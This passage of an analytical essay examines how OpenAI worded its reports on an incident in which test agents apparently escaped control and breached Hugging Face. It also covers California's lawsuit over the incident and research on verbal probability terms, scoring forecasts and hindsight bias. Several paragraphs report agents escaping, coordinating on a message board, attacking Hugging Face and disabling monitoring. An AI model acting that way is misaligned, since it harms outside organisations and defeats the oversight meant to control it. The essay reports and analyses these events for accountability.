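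OpenAI therefore knew that anything it admitted could become evidence. Outsiders cannot tell whether this affected its wording, but the two documents it published that day differ on the points a plaintiff would care about.

### "Could", "should" and "contributed"

In a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. OpenAI wrote in its summary that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but used "could have" in its technical report. "Should have" is closer to an admission that the company failed to take reasonable care. Neither wording is an admission that an earlier response would have prevented the attack.

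The summary contains an admission that deals with cause more directly. OpenAI wrote, without hedging, that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings "also contributed to this incident". It also wrote that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI based this on tests after the event. A plaintiff could use that claim to argue that the company had a suitable safeguard and didn't apply it.

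OpenAI's cautious "could have" had little effect on how others described the report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the sentence accurately, but its headline emphasises what the company saw. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* calls OpenAI's verdict "careful", but its headline claims more than OpenAI did. OpenAI had written about an earlier response, and a further inference is needed to say whether that response would have stopped the breach.

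### What California alleges

California opened a formal investigation of the incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens by alleging all its facts "based on information and belief", which means that the state believes them but isn't vouching for them from personal knowledge. The phrase covers the attack on Hugging Face, which both companies have documented, and the claim that OpenAI's culture puts growth before safety, which is much harder to verify. This wording protects the writer, but readers can't tell from it which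 claim is better supported.

In June, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI over its products, alleging the company's public statements "upon personal knowledge" and everything else "upon information and belief". Labeling these claims separately is an improvement, as long as readers remember that Florida can know what OpenAI said without knowing whether it was true.

The opening paragraphs of California's complaint allege that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. This is a harsher claim than "could have" or "should have", which those paragraphs don't quote. Ignoring a sign, unlike missing it, requires that someone at the company noticed it. OpenAI's account gives some support to both verbs, because responders found the message board in June and let the tests continue, while the leaders in July reportedly didn't know about it. By writing "or", California avoided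 having to choose between them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the allegation as OpenAI having "ignored obvious signs", which omits the possibility that it missed them.

Another passage conflicts with what OpenAI has published. California writes that OpenAI "claims" it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity itself on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day, after connecting the two events. OpenAI may have told the state something different in private, but the passage gives no source. By the definitions used here, California's statement is a disputed claim about what OpenAI said.

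### Does the lawsuit punish candour?

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint cites two later disclosures by the company. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies could conclude that they shouldn't publish such findings.

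California also used OpenAI's disclosures to regulators against it. The state says OpenAI "recently admitted" to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. It should be easy to verify from OpenAI's letters that it gave the state the higher number. Whether every case was a "loss of control" depends on the definition, and the complaint's opening paragraphs don't give one.

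But most of the state's argument is about statements that OpenAI made too confidently or did not make at all. California says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight. If that assurance was false, a less confident one would have left the company less exposed. Silence does not appear to have been a safe alternative. The gap between 80 and 27 would have looked worse if OpenAI had published fewer incidents, and the state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

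A second lawsuit shows how a court filing can leave out a company's uncertainty about an incident. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four nonprofits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, cites news reports that companies were "investigating" dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. Its next sentence begins "These attacks included", and one of the examples is a false report to the Philadelphia police. But an event under investigation may turn out to be nothing, and a false police report isn't a cyberattack.

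OpenAI hasn't answered these points one by one in public. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. In a statement that Smalley quotes, OpenAI points to its technical report and says it "commissioned and published a separate independent report". The investigators from METR and Redwood Research took no payment and published the report themselves. OpenAI had excluded its own response to the incident from their scope, so their report can't be used to judge whether OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs, as alleged.

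### When hedging stops working

If precise admissions are risky, a company could hedge everything. A statement like "Several factors may have contributed" is true whether the chance is 1% or 99%, and no later discovery can prove it wrong. Readers learn almost nothing from it, and a regulator can't use it to decide who was responsible.

US securities law limits how far a company can avoid liability by phrasing a claim as an opinion, and the same limits would suit incident reports. In *Omnicare* (2015), a company had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning,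 "we believe the agent misread the request" implies that somebody has looked at the session.

A company can also be penalized for presenting a known fact as uncertain. In October 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the technology company Unisys $4 million. The Commission found that Unisys had described the risk of cyber incidents as hypothetical although it knew that intruders had already broken into its systems. Unisys settled without admitting or denying the findings.

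These rules protect investors, and a court wouldn't automatically apply them to a postmortem. Regulators can still use them to tell honest doubt from self-protection, by asking whether the company has a record that would settle the question and whether anyone has read it. The shop would be hiding a fact if it wrote "some customer records may have been affected" when its log lists 4,180 deleted records. If nobody kept the lookup tool's output, the shop can honestly write "the tool may have returned the wrong accounts", but it should add that the output no longer exists.

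## Experiments on whether confidence labels work

Psychologists have tested words like "likely" on thousands of readers, mostly with sentences about climate change and national security. Readers understand these words much better when the probability is printed beside them, and stated probabilities also let people check a writer's accuracy. Readers tend to mistake confidence levels for likelihoods. None of the experiments described here used an AI incident report or a software postmortem, so applying their results to AI incidents is an inference.

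### Words that people agree on

Sherman Kent found that his CIA colleagues meant very different things by "a serious possibility". A later survey, in the 1960s, showed which other expressions had the same problem. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports the answers of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts gave the chance out of 100 they thought each of 41 expressions stood for, and the policy officers did the same for a shorter list. Wark counted a consensus on an expression if at least 70% of the answers were within 10 points of the most common one.

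The table gives the analysts' answers for words that often appear in incident reports.

| Expression | Most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| "Are" | 100 | 96% |
| "Probably" | 75 | 90% |
| "Likely" | 70 | 83% |
| "May" | 50 | 73% |
| "Apparently" | 70 | 58% |
| "Suggests" | 60 | 58% |
| "Believe" | 70 | 55% |
| "Possibly" | 50 | 53% |
| "Reportedly" | 50 | 35% |

The analysts took a plain "are" to mean practically 100%. So when a company states an inference without a hedge, as Microsoft did when it wrote that its signing key was in a crash dump, it claims near certainty, even if it doesn't mean to.

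The apparent consensus on "may" is misleading because Wark recorded the midpoint when people gave a range. Someone who thought "may" covered everything from 10% to 90% was counted as answering 50%. A company that writes "may have contributed" can't assume that readers will take it to mean a 50% chance.

The policy officers consistently gave lower probabilities than the analysts. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 90% among analysts and 80% among policy officers. The survey was informal, and people who dislike putting numbers on words may not have replied. Still, only one of the 303 respondents rejected numbers for every expression.

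People's readings of a word may also change with the context. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of this research, describes findings that each person reads a word fairly consistently but that readings differ a lot between people. One person may take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%. Other studies in the review dispute that individuals are consistent.

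### A glossary compared with numbers in the text

Organisations that define their likelihood terms usually put the definitions in a separate table. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether this works for the UN's climate reports. The researchers gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from a report, some slightly altered, and asked what probability its authors had in mind. One group got no guidance, and another could open the official table at any time. Two more groups saw a range printed beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". One saw the official ranges and the other narrower ones.

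When the text gave no numbers, 53% of people's best estimates were outside the official ranges, compared with 41% when it did. Most errors were towards the middle of the scale. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely", officially above 90%, to mean less than 70%. For "very unlikely", officially below 10%, the median estimate was 33% without numbers and 17% with them.

A much larger study had similar results. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. The study collected almost 11,000 valid responses, according to Budescu (2016) in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. Estimates matched the official meaning 27% of the time when readers had only a glossary, and 40% of the time when the sentence included the probability range.

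Even 40% is low for people who had the answer in front of them. Budescu told SciDev.Net that readers' own views about the climate may have affected their answers. Readers who already distrust a company may be affected in the same way when they read its incident reports. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped write one of the UN reports, saw no reason to change the format because policymakers from the 195 countries had raised no serious objection to it. But people who misread a term usually don't know it, so a lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood.

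Wintle, Fraser and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Verbal probabilities*, using US intelligence agencies' seven-band scale, whose ranges don't overlap. They randomly assigned 924 people to one of four formats and showed each person eight statements from intelligence reports. For each statement, people gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writer meant, along with their best estimate.

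Wintle and colleagues mainly scored how far each person's range overlapped the official one. If someone takes "likely" to mean 60–75% and the official range is 55–80%, the ranges share 15 of the 25 points they cover together, so the score is 60%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this penalises people for being precise, since this person's whole range lies within the official one. They rescored the same data and gave such answers 100%.

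| Format | Overlap, original scoring | Overlap, second scoring | Best estimates in the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Pop-up on the word | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Brackets clearly worked best under both methods. The table and the pop-up did poorly mainly because people rarely used them. Only 47% of the people given a link to the table opened it, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight statements.

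The result for brackets probably overstates how well they would work in practice, because people who see "likely (55–80%)" and then have to say what "likely" means can copy the numbers. The experiment shows that they noticed the range, but not that they would use it when deciding whether to repair a tool or sue a company. Still, brackets take almost no effort to add, and readers have to notice the range before they can use it.

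People also disagreed more about negative terms. Their best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely". A report could therefore say that an agent "likely (55–80%) left the payment records alone" instead of saying that it was unlikely to have touched them.

### Choosing better words, or shades of grey

A company could also choose ranges that fit how people already use the words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues did this with 34 Canadian intelligence analysts, then tested the new ranges on 27 British ones. The British analysts' readings agreed with the best new list 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the US list and 56% for Britain's own.

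Some of this improvement may come from wider ranges. In a parallel test with climate reports, the official range for "very likely" was above 90%, while the new ranges started at 65% or 75%. A wider range is more likely to match readers' interpretations, but it is less informative. For an AI company, printing the existing ranges in the text is simpler than inventing new ones.

US intelligence officials have considered using colour and shading to show uncertainty. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, gave 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets charts that linked people to an insurgent group. The links showed probability through words, darkness or thickness, and the participants judged how likely each person was to be a member. Words conveyed differences in probability better than thickness did, but no better than darkness. Judgements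 differed considerably between participants in all three formats. Nobody told the participants what the shades meant, so shading might work better with a key, but this experiment gives companies no reason to replace words with shading.

### When "high confidence" sounds like "very likely"

Confidence levels have done worse than likelihood terms. In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2022) ran two experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Both analysts and other participants consistently confused confidence with probability.

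Suppose a report puts the chance that an agent misread a request at 70%. "High confidence" should suggest a range of perhaps 65–75%, and "low confidence" a wider range with the same middle, perhaps 45–95%. In the experiments, however, confidence terms moved the middle of people's ranges more than they changed the width. Readers who respond this way would think the misreading more probable in the high-confidence report.

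Readers aren't always wrong to adjust a stated likelihood because of its confidence label, since a writer who pairs "almost certainly" with low confidence may have overstated the likelihood. But a report can't rely on readers to make the right adjustment. When Irwin and Mandel asked for the best estimate and the bounds at slightly different times, about a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the other participants gave inconsistent numbers for "likely" and "unlikely".

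Readers do much better when they are given the reasons behind a confidence level. Friedman and Zeckhauser tested their three components of confidence on 223 national security officials at the National War College. Each official read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. The descriptions gave a probability, then stated in ordinary words how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how much they disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change their view. The researchers varied each of these at random.

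All three components affected the officials' answers, mostly in sensible ways. Whether the estimate could change had its largest effect on the officials' willingness to wait for more information. On a seven-point scale, their support for waiting was above 5 when the analysts thought their view could change, whether or not the analysts disagreed. When the analysts thought it wouldn't change, support was 5.0 if they disagreed and 4.3 if they mostly agreed.

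Writers can probably make these distinctions too. In a second experiment, Friedman and Zeckhauser asked 1,000 people recruited online to make political forecasts and rate all three components. Participants gave the three the same rating only 17% of the time. The differences also varied systematically from question to question, so they weren't just random.

These experiments show that busy officials can use information such as "our assessment could change if we keep investigating" without any training. An incident report can give them that sentence instead of a label such as "moderate confidence". The experiments didn't compare a sentence of reasons with a label, so they can't show how much better the sentence is.

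A writer could also convey confidence through the width of a printed range. In the 2009 climate experiment, people who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves. For "very likely", the average width fell from 23 points to 11. "Likely (65–70%)" might therefore convey a firmer estimate than "likely (55–80%)" without using the word "confidence".

### Scoring a stated probability

Stating a probability also lets people check the writer's accuracy later. The **Brier score** is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with a true claim counted as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. A claim given 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it proves true and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it proves false. Someone who gives every claim 50% always scores 0.25.

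Suppose three teams judge the same ten claims, of which eight turn out to be true:

- The first team gives every claim 80% and averages 0.16.
- The second gives every claim 99% and averages about 0.20, because its two errors are so expensive.
- The third gives 95% to the eight true claims and 20% to the two false ones, and averages 0.01.

The first team is perfectly calibrated at 80% but can't tell true claims from false ones. The third team can, and its score is far better. A lab should therefore check both calibration and this ability, which researchers call discrimination.

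Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, compared 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts with what happened. Both calibration and discrimination were very good. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, since events turned out as they expected more often than their probabilities implied. Ho and colleagues note that only 29.5% of these forecasts had a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the analysts expressed some doubt in most of them.

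From 2004 to 2011, Barnes encouraged a Canadian intelligence unit to put numbers beside its words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, analysts resisted at first because the numbers looked scientifically calculated. The analysts later got used to the numbers, and Barnes reported that people paid more attention to the judgments. The trial shows that an organisation can use numbers for years, but not that they made the analysts more accurate, because no comparison unit used only words.

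Vague wording makes scoring much harder. In later research on intelligence forecasts, the researchers could not code 1,609 forecasts and recommended more precise language. The analysts still did much better than guesswork when the researchers assigned 50% to every uncodable forecast. A company whose postmortems mostly say "may have contributed" would have the same problem, and it would learn very little by assigning 50% to everything.

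### How much accuracy do bands lose?

A company with a numerical estimate can publish the number or round it to a word. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to test how rounding affects accuracy. They replaced people's numbers with broader categories, including the bands that US intelligence analysts use, and found that this consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

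The best forecasters lost the most accuracy when their estimates were rounded. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, discussing an earlier draft of the paper, quotes Barbara Mellers as saying that rounding discards the beliefs of "the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters". Jeffrey Friedman told the museum that precise numbers helped especially with very rare events, which is another reason to give a number when an incident has a small chance of causing terrible harm.

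Publishing a range instead of an exact probability loses little accuracy for an ordinary claim about a cause. If a well-calibrated writer's estimate is *p* and readers replace it with *r*, the expected Brier score gets worse by exactly (*p* − *r*)². Suppose the writer thinks there is a 78% chance that a misreading was the cause and publishes "likely (55–80%)". Readers who take the middle of the range, 67.5%, lose about 0.011. The loss can be much larger when readers misunderstand a word. If a writer means 5% by "very unlikely" and a reader takes it to mean 33%, as the median reader without numbers did in the 2009 climate experiment, the loss is about 0.078. A company should therefore print ranges beside its confidence words before considering whether to use exact percentages instead.

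Numerical confidence levels can also do harm. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran experiments with 407 national security officials. Officials who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information. But when officials had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made overconfidence worse, particularly among those who were already poor at estimating. A company that asks its engineers for numerical estimates should therefore also score those estimates and show the engineers the results.

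### Scoring a lab's past postmortems

An AI lab could start with the postmortems it already has:

1. Somebody copies every causal claim as the lab first published it, without looking up what happened later.
2. Two people independently give each claim the probability they think its wording conveys. Claims with a printed likelihood don't need this step.
3. The lab writes down what would settle each claim, such as a rerun that reproduces the fault, or a supplier's log.
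4. People who didn't write the postmortems, and who don't know the probabilities, decide whether each claim proved true, proved false or remains unsettled.

The lab should score a fault's existence separately from its influence, as Australian accident investigators do.

The most serious obstacle is that many claims will remain unsettled. Suppose a lab finds 100 claims that it had worded as about 80% likely. It can settle 30 of them, and 21 prove true. The average Brier score for those 30 is (21 × 0.04 + 9 × 0.64) / 30, or 0.22, only slightly better than saying 50% every time. With 30 claims, even a perfectly calibrated writer would score this badly or worse about 13% of the time. If the other 70 claims could all be true or all be false, the share of true claims among all 100 could be anywhere from 21% to 91%.

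The settled claims probably aren't typical either. Engineers often reopen an investigation because the fault has come back, which happens more often when the first explanation was wrong, so scoring only those cases would make the writers look worse than they are. If a lab settles mainly the easy cases, its writers will look better.

A fairer method is to choose some claims at random on the day the lab publishes them, then pay to find out whether they are true, even if nothing goes wrong again. Some causes would still be impossible to determine because nobody kept the records, but AI agents can already trace certain software faults cheaply.

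In *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology), psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argues that nobody can know how well experts judge their own knowledge unless the experts state their confidence explicitly and then compare it with experience. He adds that experts in fields well beyond intelligence analysis are reluctant to do this, and that even some weather forecasters would rather communicate less than they know.

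### What doctors learned from grading drug reactions

Medicine has used confidence labels in incident reports for decades. When a patient becomes ill after taking a drug, doctors and regulators grade how likely the drug is to have caused the illness. The World Health Organization's system uses the categories "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", plus two more for cases that nobody can grade. "Conditional" means more data is needed or on its way. "Unassessable" means the information is inadequate and nobody can add to it. AI companies could copy this distinction to separate logs that nobody has read yet from logs that no longer exist.

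Trained people often disagree about which confidence label to use. In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981), two physicians and four pharmacists independently graded 63 suspected reactions as definite, probable, possible or doubtful. Pairs of raters agreed on only 38% to 63% of the cases. Kappa, the agreement statistic that MIT later used to test its AI incident tracker, was between 0.21 and 0.40.

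The same people later graded the cases again using a questionnaire. Its questions included whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether it improved when the patient stopped, whether it returned when the patient took the drug again, and whether anything else could explain it. Each answer added or subtracted points, and the total determined the label. Agreement rose to between 83% and 92%, and kappa to between 0.69 and 0.86.

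Expertise alone doesn't seem to make judgments consistent. Arimone, Bégaud and colleagues (2005), in *Agreement of expert judgment in causality assessment of adverse drug reactions*, asked five senior experts to judge suspected reactions without a questionnaire. Agreement between the experts was low, with a kappa of about 0.2.

The questions are easy to adapt to AI incidents. Engineers can ask whether the failures began after the suspected change, whether they stopped when engineers reversed it and returned when engineers restored it, and whether something else could explain them. Engineers can also restore the suspected cause more safely than doctors can, because they can do it in a copy of the system.

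However, two people who answer the same questions about the same file will tend to get the same total even if the questionnaire is inaccurate, for example because it gives too many points for timing. Nobody could check most of the 63 cases against a known answer. The points also aren't probabilities, so a "probable" reaction on this scale isn't necessarily 55–80% likely. An AI company could use such a questionnaire to make its investigators consistent, but it would still have to score their claims to learn whether they were right.

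### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether readers trust a source less when it admits uncertainty, as companies may worry they will. In five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, 5,780 people read facts about subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Most of that fall came from vague verbal statements, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower, while numerical ranges did little or no harm to trust.

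This is encouraging, but a statistics office reporting on migration is in a different position from a company explaining its own failure. Readers may suspect the company of hedging to protect itself, or find it less believable when it sounds confident because they expect it to defend itself. Either effect could be larger than those measured in these experiments.

Trust in a forecaster also depends on whether the forecast event happens. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, compared forecasters who used words with forecasters who used numbers. Those who used numbers kept more credibility when an event they had called improbable happened, but less when it didn't. For events the forecasters had called probable, the format made no difference. A company therefore can't count on numbers to improve its reputation.

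Collins and Mandel also found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than numbers did, but conveyed the probability less clearly. A customer who reads that a leak of payment details is "unlikely" may take that as advice not to worry. If the report instead gives "about a 15% chance", the customer decides whether to worry, and may well want to cancel a card.

### Hindsight

Almost everyone who reads an incident report already knows that something went wrong. *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) tested how knowing an outcome affects people's judgment of how likely it was. Participants read about a historical conflict, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas, and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who were first told that a particular outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability than those who were not, even when it wasn't the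 true outcome. Other participants were asked to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but they still overestimated how well they could have predicted it.

The same effect could make warning signs look more obvious than they were. OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board in June 2026 and let the tests continue. Everyone who now judges that decision knows the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. This is a reason to ask what the responders could have inferred from the records they had at the time, though it doesn't excuse the decision.

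People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked people to estimate the chances of various events. Afterwards, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened.

A dated likelihood protects against this second problem. If engineers write "20% chance that the agents can reach the internet" before a test, nobody has to rely on memory later. The written estimate helps much less with the first problem. Someone who knows that the agents did reach the internet may decide that 20% was absurdly low, or that anyone who wrote 20% should have stopped the test. Reviewers could reduce the bias by having some people judge the decision from the original records before they learn the outcome. This will be difficult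 for a famous incident, but a company could do it for small ones.

### A trial with AI incident reports

A direct test would need incidents whose true causes are known. Researchers could create them by running an AI agent in an isolated copy of a business and planting a fault, such as a lookup tool that sometimes returns the wrong accounts. Investigators who don't know about the fault would write up the evidence. The researchers could then produce four versions of each report that differ only in how they express uncertainty:

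- Ordinary prose, as in most company postmortems
- The same prose with a likelihood and its range beside each inference
- The second version with a high, moderate or low confidence level added
- The second version with a sentence added to explain what the estimate rests on and which missing record could change it

Engineers, regulatory staff and ordinary customers would each read one randomly chosen version. They would sort claims into verified, inferred and disputed, estimate the probability that the stated cause is correct, choose which record to request next, and decide which repair to pay for. Because the researchers know the planted fault, they could score the estimates and repair choices. They should also ask some readers to write a headline and a two-sentence summary, since journalists often drop hedges.

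The readers would then learn the true cause, rate the company's honesty and its responsibility for the harm, and try to recall how confident the report had been. This would test trust and hindsight with the kind of document that companies publish. Some reports should turn out right and others wrong, because Collins and Mandel's results depended so much on the outcome.

The trial would need a lot of people. Suppose 50% of those who read ordinary prose choose the right repair, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of readers in each group has to be about

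(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

or more than 1,500 for four groups. Recruiting that many customers online would be easy, but recruiting 1,500 regulators wouldn't be. Each regulator could read several reports about different incidents, which would reduce the number needed. The researchers should publish their main comparisons in advance, because with so many outcomes a few will look significant by chance.

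Existing experiments suggest that printed ranges should bring readers' estimates closer to what the writers meant, and that a "high confidence" label should push the estimates up even though the likelihood is the same. If the sentence about the missing record leads more people to request the right record, and the label doesn't, companies can drop the label.

A second trial should study the writers, because most of the benefit of labels may come before anyone reads the report. Teams would investigate the same planted faults, and a randomly chosen half of the teams would have to label every claim with a confidence level and name the record behind it. The researchers would count how many false claims each team published as fact and how often it went back to look for evidence. Experiments on readers can't show whether such a requirement would have stopped Microsoft from publishing its crash dump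 claim.
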